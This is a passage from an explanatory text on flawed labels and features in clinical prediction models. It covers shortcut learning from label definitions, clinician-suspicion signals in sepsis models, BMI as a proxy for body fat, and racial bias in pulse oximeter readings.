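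Suppose a hospital wants a model to estimate the liver score of 100 patients, 76 of whom have a bilirubin level of 1.2 or less and therefore score 0. If the model receives bilirubin as a feature, it only has to learn the score's four cut-offs to be right about all 100. The hospital then uses the model on a ward where doctors seldom order the test. The software replaces each missing value with an average, say 1.0, so the model gives every patient a score of 0. It is still right about 76 patients, the same as always guessing 0, but it misses all 24 who have liver trouble.

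Hagmann and colleagues ran this experiment with records of 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. Their neural network used 43 features, including bilirubin, and was 97% accurate on test data. When they replaced bilirubin with its average, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly the share of cases whose true score was 0.

They attribute the failure to the network never having learned to use the other features. Their results only partly support this, because a second network, trained without bilirubin from the start, also reached an accuracy of just 76%. The other features may not have contained enough information. Either way, the original 97% accuracy was not evidence that the network could recognize a failing liver without bilirubin, the one test that defines the condition.

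To find such features, the researchers fit a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so shows what each contributes. They first look for the simplest model that reproduces the labels almost perfectly, then add the other features and check whether their curves become flat. The model explained 26% of the variation in liver scores without bilirubin and 100% with it, and the other features' curves flattened when bilirubin was included. The method also works on a finished model whose training data is not shared, if its predictions are analyzed instead of the labels.

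For the full Sepsis-3 label, the procedure identified a single feature, suspected infection, which explained 98% of the variation. The SOFA score added nothing because nearly everyone in intensive care has failing organs, so 98% of the observations with a suspected infection also met the SOFA condition. Under the usual rule, "suspected infection" means that clinicians drew a blood culture and gave antibiotics, so it records what clinicians did rather than a measurement of the patient's body. In this dataset, a model trained to recognize sepsis would mostly have learned to recognize patients whom doctors were already treating for an infection.

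Predicting a future label from present measurements is less obviously circular, but Hagmann and colleagues expect the problem to persist because measurements change slowly and researchers often fill gaps by carrying the last value forward. For example, if bilirubin is measured on Monday but not on Tuesday, Monday's value is used for Tuesday's label. Hagmann and colleagues suggest either excluding the measurements that define the label from the features or training a model to forecast those measurements and then applying the definition to the forecast.

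The same question arises for kidney disease, which doctors diagnose partly from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) counts creatinine and other diagnostic measurements as data leakage, meaning information that a model would not have at the time of prediction. Hagmann and colleagues reject that term because doctors may legitimately use creatinine results for diagnosis. Their view is more accurate when the result is already available, but then the doctor can apply the definition directly and does not need the model. The patients who could benefit from a prediction are those whose creatinine nobody has measured, like the woman with back pain.

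### Features that record clinicians' suspicion

Clinicians' judgment affects the features as well as the labels. A laboratory test produces a result, but the order also shows that a clinician thought the test worth doing. Agniel and colleagues compared these two kinds of information as predictors of three-year survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 common tests, they predicted survival from either the result or the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind).

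Having had a test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 174 tests, results or timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and for 118 of these, timing predicted survival better than results did. Timing is informative because doctors rarely order blood tests before dawn for people who are well. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 p.m. Having a test can also be associated with better survival, as it was for cholesterol tests, which are typical of routine checkups.

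These simple models each covered only one test, so they do not show that timing would outweigh results in a model with hundreds of features. But a much larger study, of about 42.9 million hospitalizations, points in the same direction (Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021, cited in Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*). Its models used only administrative data and records of the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, and performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

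Agniel and colleagues regard such patterns as useful information about patients' health, and for some purposes they are right. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need, for example, can use patterns that reflect its doctors' concerns. The same patterns are a problem in a model meant to warn those doctors, because it may only tell them what they already know. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model predicts death as staff disconnect a ventilator, after the family has decided to end treatment.

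Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary data leakage. Using a discharge code to predict something earlier in the same stay is leakage, because the code did not yet exist. An order for a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis, may be in the record well before the prediction, so checking timestamps will not reveal a problem. But the prediction is of little use as an early warning, because the doctor who ordered the test already suspects sepsis. A model that relies on such orders will also be weakest in places where clinicians are slow to suspect sepsis, which are the places that most need a warning.

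### Sepsis alerts before clinicians act

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, including 3,766 in which the patient developed sepsis. The model produced a new score every 20 minutes, and the researchers used each patient's highest score within a given period. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognized the problem. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

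| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The model's features included antibiotics, so part of its apparent ability to predict probably came from detecting treatment that had already begun.

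An earlier cut-off also leaves less data about the patient, so clinicians' behavior does not explain all of the last drop. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cut-off, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. About 60% of the drop in Epic's model could thus reflect the harder task. Even the comparison model may have depended partly on clinicians' judgment. Yang and colleagues note that suspicion can also lead staff to take more physiological measurements.

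Epic released a second version in 2022, and it is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

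The Massachusetts results are less consistent. Dutta and colleagues found no loss in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they excluded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. Yang and colleagues caution that such a drop does not show exactly how much clinicians' judgment contributed, because changing the cut-off also changes which patients and predictions are compared.

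How researchers count predictions makes a larger difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalizations in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before onset, but only 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Counting predictions separately is closer to what a nurse sees when looking at the current score.

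Whatever the cut-off, Sepsis-3 counts a patient as a case only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. If a model flags a patient with sepsis whom nobody suspects, an evaluation that uses this label therefore counts a false alarm. The label is also late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read accounts of eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time that Sepsis-3 assigned. A model could predict that onset several hours ahead and still be too late to change these clinicians' treatment decisions.

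### Labels extracted from text

Free text contains much information that is never coded, so developers also use software to extract labels from it. Many of the labels in large public collections of chest X-rays come from radiologists' written reports. Rule-based programs search a report for the name of a finding and classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Language models can do this without a hand-written rule for every phrase. Developers usually test the software by comparing its labels with those of an expert who reads the same text, so the test does not detect errors in the text itself.

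In the Los Angeles study, chart review could not show how many women had premenstrual syndrome, because doctors had seldom recorded it. The human reviewers agreed almost perfectly about what the charts showed, with an average kappa of 0.96 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Among patients without a code for premenstrual syndrome, 98% had no sign of it in their charts either. Yet fewer than 1% of the women had a code for it, while surveys elsewhere put its prevalence at around 50%. Many of the women in the study were past the age at which it occurs, but that cannot account for a gap this large.

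In the German hospitals, only 30.7% of sepsis cases had a sepsis code, while a program that found every mention of the word "sepsis" would have detected 49.7%. The study physicians found the other half by applying the clinical criteria to the rest of the chart. A language model could try to do this too, but its labels would then depend on recorded measurements and treatments. A prediction model that received these as features could again learn the definition instead of the disease.

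## Body mass index as a stand-in for body fat and health

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters. Unlike a diagnosis code, which depends on what a clinician notices and writes down, it requires only a scale and a measuring rod. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) traces the idea to Adolphe Quetelet in the 19th century and credits Ancel Keys with popularizing it in the early 1970s. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines overweight as a BMI from 25 to just under 30 and obesity as a BMI of 30 or more. A model can use BMI as a label when predicting who has obesity, or as a feature when predicting diabetes or heart disease.

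### From weight and height to disease

Judging someone's health from BMI takes three inferences: from weight and height to total body fat, from total fat to where the fat lies, and from the amount and location of fat to disease. Location matters because fat in and around organs such as the liver (visceral fat) carries a higher risk than fat under the skin of the arms and legs.

Consider two men who are both 180 cm tall and weigh 98 kg. Each has a BMI of 98 / 1.8² = 30.2, so both have obesity by the usual definition. One lifts weights and has 15% body fat, or about 15 kg. The other has little muscle and 40% body fat, or about 39 kg. BMI is the same for both because it adds fat to everything else:

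BMI = fat mass / height² + lean mass / height²

Fat contributes 4.5 to the weightlifter's BMI and fat-free mass contributes 25.7. For the other man, the figures are 12.1 and 18.1. A third man of the same height weighs 78 kg and has 32% body fat. His BMI of 24.1 is normal, but he carries about 10 kg more fat than the weightlifter.

### How well BMI detects excess fat

The usual reference standard for body fat is dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a scan that separates fat from lean tissue and bone. *Diagnostic Performance of BMI and Waist Circumference in Detecting Excess Adiposity* (Lin, Tandar and colleagues, 2026) compared BMI with DXA in 10,747 American adults aged 20 to 59 from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which measures a nationally representative sample. The researchers defined excess fat as at least 30% of body weight in men and 42% in women.

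A BMI cutoff of 30 detected 74.6% of the people who had excess fat by this standard and correctly ruled out 82.2% of those who did not (the specificity). A third of the people at or above the cutoff did not have excess fat. The errors differed greatly between groups. The last two columns of the table below follow from the detection rates, specificities and predictive values that Lin and colleagues report.

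| Group | Detection rate | Specificity | Excess fat by DXA | BMI of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 74.6% | 82.2% | 33% | 36% |
| White | 73.8% | 84.4% | 33% | 35% |
| Black | 87.9% | 73.3% | 31% | 46% |
| Mexican | 79.7% | 74.9% | 40% | 47% |
| Asian | 38.4% | 93.3% | 22% | 14% |
| Men | 70.0% | 82.0% | 33% | 35% |
| Women | 79.4% | 82.4% | 32% | 38% |

(The paper gives 36.4% as the share of all adults with excess fat, but its other figures imply 33%. The higher number matches the share with a BMI of 30 or more.)

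Black adults were slightly less likely than White adults to have excess fat as measured by DXA, but far more likely to be classified as having obesity by BMI. BMI erred in the other direction for Asian adults, missing more than six in ten of those with excess fat.

A model calibrated to BMI-based labels in each group would reproduce these errors. Its predictions would average 14% for Asian adults, of whom 22% have excess fat, and 46% for Black adults, of whom 31% do. If its features included height and weight, it could also score almost perfectly by relearning the BMI formula, as the liver model relearned the cut-offs for bilirubin.

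### Why a high correlation does not protect an analysis

Researchers often defend using BMI in population studies by arguing that individual errors average out. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) tested this argument with NHANES data in *Do We Really Even Need Data*. They treated BMI as a simple prediction of body fat and examined what happens when an analyst uses it as if it were measured body fat.

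The researchers defined obesity in three ways: a BMI above 30; a waist of at least 102 cm in men or 88 cm in women; and body fat by DXA above 30% in men or 42% in women. BMI and waist circumference both correlated strongly with DXA body fat. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each definition to estimate how obesity varies with age, sex and race. The estimates from BMI and waist circumference differed from the DXA estimates in size, and sometimes in sign. An analyst using BMI could therefore conclude that one group has more obesity than another when it has less.

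The table above shows how this can happen. For any two groups,

difference in proxy = difference in construct + difference in average error

BMI overstates the prevalence of excess fat by about 15 percentage points among Black adults and 2 points among White adults. Because of this 13-point difference in error, excess fat appears 11 points more common among Black adults than White adults when it is actually 2 points less common. A proxy can correlate highly with the construct across the whole population even when its average error differs between groups.

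Salerno and colleagues give a starker example with simulated data. The outcome is the sum of ten independent variables, each with a true slope of 1, plus some noise. They trained a model to predict the outcome from nine of the variables, then used its predictions in place of the outcome to estimate the slope of the tenth. The estimate was close to zero. The predictions were useless for estimating that slope even though they were good overall (the best possible prediction from those nine variables would have a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome). BMI has a similar problem because its formula leaves out sex, age and ancestry, and the regressions were meant to estimate how those variables relate to body fat.

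Treating the proxy as a measurement also makes the results look too certain, because the standard errors ignore the uncertainty in estimating body fat from BMI. Salerno and colleagues brought the estimates closer to those from DXA by using participants who had both BMI and DXA measurements.

### Sex, age and ancestry

Women typically have a higher percentage of body fat than men, so the DXA thresholds differ by 12 percentage points, but the BMI threshold is the same for both sexes.

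The relation between BMI and body fat changes as a person ages. If a man loses 5 kg of muscle over several decades and gains 5 kg of fat, his BMI stays the same. If he also becomes shorter, his BMI rises. At a constant 98 kg, shrinking from 180 to 177 cm raises it from 30.2 to 31.3. NHANES did not give DXA scans to people aged 60 or over, so the comparisons above leave out the ages at which these changes matter most.

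The BMI threshold of 30 for obesity dates from 1993 and is based on studies of almost exclusively White populations, according to *COVID-19 Outcomes in Minority Ethnic Groups*. Many Asian people develop diabetes or heart disease at a lower BMI. The WHO has therefore concluded that risk in Asian populations may be increased from a BMI of 23 and high above 27.5 (*Update on Obesity and Its Relationship to Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*). Some countries have set their own definitions, including South Korea, where obesity begins at a BMI of 25 (*Clinical evaluation and treatment of obesity in women across selected life stages* gives the full classification).

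Lower cut-offs detect more cases but also produce more false positives. When Lin and colleagues lowered the BMI cut-off for Asian adults from 30 to 27.5, the detection rate rose from 38.4% to 62.3%, but specificity fell from 93.3% to 83.8%.

In *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*, Caleyachetty and colleagues followed 1,472,819 people in England through their health records. They set each ethnic group's obesity cut-off at the BMI where its members developed type 2 diabetes as often as White people with a BMI of 30, after adjusting for age and sex. The cut-offs were 23.9 for South Asian people, 26.6 for Arab people, 26.9 for Chinese people and 28.1 for Black people.

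If the construct is body fat, the DXA results imply that a cut-off of 30 labels too many Black adults as obese and should be higher. The English study implies that it should be lower if the construct is the risk of diabetes. The two studies come from different countries, and the English one relies on recorded diagnoses of diabetes, which can be incomplete. But a group can have less fat and more diabetes than another at the same BMI, so no single cut-off could be right for both purposes.

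### BMI as a feature for metabolic risk

BMI can also mislead when it is used as a feature. About 91% of the English cohort was White and 5% was South Asian. A diabetes model fitted to such records without ethnicity would mostly reflect how risk rises with BMI in White people. It would give a South Asian patient with a BMI of 24 a low score, although she is about as likely to develop diabetes as a White patient of the same age with a BMI of 30. Including ethnicity would only roughly correct this, because categories as broad as "Asian" combine people with very different bodies and circumstances.

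Features that measure where fat lies could reduce the error more directly. *Beyond BMI* (2026), a study of body measurement by smartphone, compared several measures with HOMA-IR, an index of insulin resistance calculated from fasting blood glucose and insulin. Insulin resistance often precedes type 2 diabetes.

| Measure | Correlation with insulin resistance |
|---|---|
| Total body fat by DXA | 0.29 |
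| BMI | 0.35 |
| Waist circumference | 0.45 |
| Distribution of fat by DXA | 0.55 |

Total fat did no better than BMI, even though DXA measures body fat far more accurately than BMI does. Information about fat distribution did help, some of which can be obtained with a tape measure. The reported p-values imply a sample of only about 65 people, so the exact order of these measures is uncertain.

In a much larger study, Matthias Jung and colleagues analyzed whole-body magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 33,432 British adults who had no diabetes or history of cardiovascular events, using software that measured fat and muscle in three dimensions. They recorded who developed diabetes or had a major cardiovascular event over a median of 4.2 years (American College of Physicians, 2025). Many of the MRI measures were strongly associated with these outcomes. But after the researchers adjusted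 for BMI and waist circumference, only the proportion of visceral fat, the amount of fat within muscle and, in men, the proportion of muscle added information. The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Derived Body Composition Measurements Predict Cardiometabolic Risk* (2025) notes that all the participants were White. The study therefore supports BMI and waist circumference as reasonable features for similar people, but it cannot show whether the two work equally well in the groups for whom BMI is least accurate.

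RSNA's *AI Model Analyses Body Composition to Predict Health Risks* describes later work on more than 66,000 people, in which the amount and quality of muscle strongly predicted diabetes, cardiovascular events and death. BMI counts a kilogram of muscle the same as a kilogram of fat. A model with no other measure of body composition cannot separate their effects, even if one lowers risk and the other raises it, so it would assign the weightlifter and his counterpart the same risk.

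### The Lancet Commission's definition

In January 2025 a commission of 56 experts convened by the journal *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed to stop diagnosing obesity from BMI alone. Diagnosis by BMI conflates having excess fat with being ill because of it. The commission's definition, which the University of Cambridge's *Global Commission proposes major overhaul of obesity diagnosis, going beyond BMI* summarizes, treats the two separately.

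Doctors can confirm excess fat in any of these ways:

- a high BMI plus one other high measure of body size (waist circumference, waist-to-hip ratio or waist-to-height ratio)
- two of those other measures, whatever the BMI
- a direct measurement of fat, for example by DXA
- a BMI above 40, at which doctors can simply assume excess fat

A person with excess fat has "clinical obesity" if the fat has impaired the function of an organ or substantially limits everyday activities such as bathing and dressing. The commission lists 18 criteria for adults, including breathlessness, heart failure, and knee or hip pain with stiffness, which count only if excess fat is the cause. Someone with excess fat but no such problem has "preclinical obesity", which the commission considers a risk factor for future illness. BMI remains a screening tool.

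### What reclassification found

Fourman, Awwad and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort*, applied the new definition of obesity to 301,026 adults in All of Us, a large American research program. The share with obesity rose from 42.9% to 68.6%, and 678 people no longer counted as having obesity. The increase came from 78,047 people, a quarter of the cohort, whose BMI was below the traditional threshold but who had at least two other high measures. This group included 32.5% of men and 21.7% of women. Among Asian participants, the prevalence of obesity rose from 27.0% to 51.4%, even though the researchers had already used a lower BMI cut-off for them. Among people aged 70 or over, it reached 78.3%. *Clinical value of the new obesity definition for cardiovascular events* reports a rise from 26.3% to 67.2% in a Middle Eastern cohort.

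Whether BMI missed all these people depends on how accurate the new criteria are. About 80% of American adults have a waist-to-height ratio above 0.5, the threshold for a high ratio, according to *Body Mass Index and Anthropometric Criteria to Assess Obesity*. In the DXA comparison, that threshold detected 99.5% of people with excess fat but had a specificity of 33%. Requiring both a high ratio and a large waist was therefore almost the same as requiring a large waist alone. That rule detected 88.5% of people with excess fat, compared with 74.6% for BMI, but specificity fell from 82.2% to 66.8%. Out of every 100 adults, it would correctly identify about 5 more people with excess fat than BMI does, and wrongly label about 10 more as having it.

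However, DXA body fat may be too strict a test, because the waist measures are meant to find abdominal fat specifically. Fourman and colleagues looked instead at who later became ill. After adjustment for age, sex and race, people with high waist measures but a BMI below the threshold developed diabetes at 2.12 times the rate of people without obesity, and those who also had a high BMI developed it at 3.95 times that rate. The new label therefore identifies a group at increased risk of diabetes.

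Dividing obesity into clinical and preclinical forms produced more mixed results. This table gives adjusted hazard ratios, which compare the rate of each outcome with the rate among people with neither obesity nor organ dysfunction.

| Group | Diabetes | Cardiovascular events | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical obesity | 3.32 | 1.40 | 1.09 |
| Organ dysfunction without obesity | 2.50 | 4.68 | 2.82 |
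| Clinical obesity | 6.11 | 5.88 | 2.71 |

Excess fat and organ dysfunction each added to the risk of diabetes. But people with organ dysfunction had about the same risk of death with or without obesity, so clinical obesity predicted death mainly because the category selects people who are already ill. The study identified organ dysfunction partly from diagnosis codes, so patients with unrecorded illness could appear to have preclinical obesity.

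Brian Lee and colleagues (2026) used examinations of 5,642 adults in the 2021–2023 NHANES to estimate how common clinical obesity is at each level of BMI. The Medical Republic's *A normal BMI doesn’t mean you aren’t clinically obese* reports that 26.1% of adults with a normal BMI had clinical obesity, as did 50.3% of those classed as overweight and 53.8% of all adults, although earlier national estimates had ranged from about 10% to 40%.

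A survey can show that someone has both a high waist-to-height ratio and high blood pressure, but not that one caused the other. Both are common enough to coincide often, so the 26.1% does not mean that excess fat has made a quarter of people with a normal BMI ill. Fourman and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They counted everyone with obesity and organ dysfunction as having clinical obesity, and they expect doctors to do the same.

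### The case for keeping BMI

Defenders of BMI rightly point out that it costs almost nothing to measure, that two nurses measuring the same patient will get nearly the same result, and that it predicts disease on average. In All of Us, people with obesity by BMI alone developed diabetes at 2.60 times the rate of others. Lin and colleagues found that BMI ranks people by excess fat almost as well as waist circumference does (AUROC 0.876 versus 0.882). Much of the disagreement between the measures therefore comes from where each cut-off lies. A developer can avoid some of it by giving a model BMI as a number instead of a yes/no category for obesity.

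Another argument is that the extra measurements rarely change the finding of excess fat in people with a high BMI. Aryee and colleagues (2025) found that 98.4% of American adults under 60 with a BMI of 30 or more had excess fat by waist circumference or DXA. Schwenk, a physician commenting on the study, concluded that measuring waists or ordering scans seems unnecessary in routine practice.

Yet by DXA alone, only 67% of such people had excess fat. Most of the discrepancy arises because Aryee and colleagues also accepted a large waist as confirmation. Big people tend to have big waists, so BMI and waist size can agree while sharing an error. Jacobs and Wallach describe this weakness of convergent validity. The confirmation rate also depends on the DXA threshold. In a Hispanic cohort in Texas, *Excess Adiposity Without Obesity in a High-Risk Population* used lower limits of 25% body fat for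 men and 35% for women, and 96% of people with a BMI of 30 or more exceeded them. But so did 90% of the whole cohort, which makes the agreement much less impressive. None of these confirmation rates cover people with excess fat and a BMI below 30, who made up 45% of everyone with high body fat in the Texas cohort.

The Endocrine Society, which had declined to co-sponsor the commission's report, published the most detailed objections to it. Muniyappa, Chukir and colleagues (2026), in *Defining disease or delaying care*, accept that waist measures capture risk that BMI misses, but doubt that the new categories will work in practice. High blood pressure and heart failure have many causes, and a primary care doctor can seldom show that body fat is responsible in a particular patient. Treatment helps even when the cause is unproven, so requiring proof could delay it.

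They also point out that a diagnosis of preclinical obesity depends on how thoroughly doctors test. A patient stays in that category until a test finds something wrong, so a clinic that offers sleep studies and liver scans will classify more of its patients as having clinical obesity than a clinic that does not. As a label for a model, the category would have the same flaw as the kidney diagnosis, which is missing for patients who were never tested.

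The commission also treats type 2 diabetes oddly. It excludes the disease from its criteria and instead requires high blood sugar together with high triglycerides and low HDL cholesterol. A patient with a mildly raised HbA1c of 6.1% and abnormal lipids can therefore have clinical obesity, while a patient with an HbA1c of 6.8%, in the diabetic range, and normal lipids may not.

Waist circumference is also harder to measure than weight. The WHO places the tape midway between the lowest rib and the top of the hip bone, while the US National Institutes of Health places it at the top of the hip bone. The resulting difference in measurements is modest in men but large in women. People who measure themselves typically underestimate their waist by 1 to 3 cm, which can move a man with a waist of 103 cm below the threshold of 102 cm.

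The choice of definition affects treatment. Among All of Us participants without diabetes who qualify for weight-loss drugs under the current BMI rules, 51% do not have clinical obesity, while 22% of those with clinical obesity do not qualify. Muniyappa and colleagues fear that insurers would read "preclinical" as "not urgent" and refuse to pay. The commission's guidance allows active treatment of preclinical obesity when the risk is high enough. The Obesity Society, some of whose members served on the commission, welcomed its work but maintains that obesity is itself a chronic disease.

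Muniyappa and colleagues note that health records still rarely contain standardized measurements of body fat or physical function, and they expect BMI combined with other diagnoses to remain the default. A developer who trains a model on such records will usually have BMI for nearly every patient but no measurement of body fat to check it against.

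## Devices, laboratory tests and histories that err differently by group

Most readings from medical devices and laboratories depend on an inference, as body mass index does, although they look more like direct measurements. The device measures light, a chemical or a volume of air, and a formula converts the result into the quantity doctors want. If the formula fits some bodies better than others, the reading has differential error before any model uses it as a feature.

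### How a pulse oximeter estimates oxygen

A pulse oximeter is a small device, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates the share of hemoglobin in arterial blood carrying oxygen. The reference standard is an arterial blood sample, which is painful to take and shows the level at only one moment. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* explains that the oximeter shines red light (660 nm) and infrared light (940 nm) into the tissue, and that hemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Blood short of oxygen absorbs more of the red light.

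Skin, bone and veins also absorb light, but by a nearly constant amount, while each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the arteries. The device therefore compares the pulsing part of each signal with the steady part:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

Manufacturers test volunteers to find which saturation corresponds to each value of R. A common textbook approximation is:

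saturation = 110 − 25 × R

An R of 0.6 gives a saturation of 95%, and an R of 1.0 gives 85%.

In theory, skin pigment should not affect a pulse oximeter's reading, because it dims the pulsing and steady light by the same fraction. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) links the bias seen in practice to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths instead of one. Pigment absorbs the shorter red wavelengths more strongly, so the light that reaches the arteries differs from the light used in calibration. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs in which pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. If R, the ratio of red to infrared absorption, rises only to 0.9 when it should reach 1.0, the device reads 87.5% instead of 85%. The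 error grows as oxygen falls and accurate readings become more important.

### Hidden low oxygen

Laboratory researchers reported this bias in 2005, but it received little attention until Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial samples taken within ten minutes. Their data covered about 10,000 patients, including adults receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan and intensive care patients at 178 hospitals. They defined hidden low oxygen ("occult hypoxemia") as an arterial saturation below 88% despite an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%, and found it about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

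Later studies mostly found smaller gaps in the same direction. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes Henry and colleagues' study of 26,603 patients, in which low oxygen that the oximeter missed was also associated with higher mortality. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* analyzed 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 patients.

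| Patients | Hidden low oxygen, White | Hidden low oxygen, Black |
|---|---|---|
| Adults at the University of Michigan (Sjoding and colleagues) | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals (Sjoding and colleagues) | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Intensive care (Henry and colleagues) | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Hospitalized children | 5.8% | 9.6% |

*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the problem outside intensive care too, on general wards in American veterans' hospitals. When an oximeter had recently agreed with an arterial sample, a later normal reading was fairly reassuring for a White patient but less so for a Black patient.

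These studies included only patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial sample, so they cannot show how common hidden low oxygen is among everyone who wears an oximeter. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* also criticizes Sjoding and colleagues, and most later researchers, for pooling devices from several manufacturers, since some models may be much better than others. Race is also only a rough guide to skin tone. The same paper cites a study of COVID-19 patients with arterial saturations of 85% to 89%, in which oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in White patients, an order that pigment alone would not predict.

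*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* avoids some of these problems by comparing skin tones directly, using five fingertip models that England's National Health Service gave to COVID-19 patients at home. At the same arterial saturation, every model gave higher readings for darker skin. Readings for patients with a median dark skin tone were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than for those with a median light skin tone, but this difference substantially changed how often the devices missed low oxygen.

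A small bias in a device's readings can cause many missed cases because many patients are close to the cut-off. Suppose a nurse calls a doctor when the reading is below 92%, and a patient's true saturation is 90%. If the device's random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and no bias, it will miss this patient 16% of the time. If it also reads 1 point too high on average, it will miss the patient 31% of the time. Greater random error also increases the number of missed cases. In about 151,000 paired readings from surgery, the average error was −0.2 points for White patients and +0.6 for Black patients, and the standard deviation of the errors was 6.3 points for White patients and 9.1 for Black patients.

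How much harm these errors cause is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients and that patients who have it fare worse. It found the evidence too limited and inconsistent for firm conclusions about how much hidden low oxygen contributes to racial differences in outcomes.

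### What regulators ask of manufacturers

In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports an analysis of the agency's clearance summaries, which found that 4.1% of those from before the recommendation and only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin color.

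Even a diverse test can hide a problem if it reports only overall accuracy. The standard measure is the root mean square error, which should be below 3 points. If 85% of the readings have an error of 2 points and the other 15%, from people with dark skin, have an error of 4 points, the overall figure is:

√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 4²) = 2.4 points

The device passes, although it fails for one group.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, adds a direct comparison between skin-tone groups. It recommends lowering the blood oxygen of at least 150 healthy volunteers in a laboratory and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings. Each of three skin-tone ranges should include at least a quarter of the volunteers. The average error should differ by less than 1.5 percentage points between any two ranges when arterial saturation is above 85%, and by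 less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

These limits would still permit differences like those in some of the British devices, which were enough to affect diagnosis. Healthy volunteers also differ from patients with poor circulation, a factor that the agency's advisers thought explained part of the disparity. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Lipnick and colleagues welcomed the draft as a major improvement but warned that it could have harmful side effects unless it was refined further.

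The FDA expects some current oximeters to meet the new criteria without major changes, and intends to review their updated labels within 30 days. But the guidance is still a draft, and would not be binding even if finalized. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* described it as "under construction" and included it on neither priority list. In October 2026 the agency made finalizing it a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

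### From the reading to scores and models

Clinical scores can turn a small error in a reading into a different decision. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to detect deterioration, normally gives 3 points for an oxygen reading of 91% or less, 2 points for 92% or 93%, 1 point for 94% or 95%, and none for 96% or more. A patient with a true saturation of 91% should get 3 points, which is enough by itself to prompt an urgent review, but gets only 1 point if the oximeter reads 94%.

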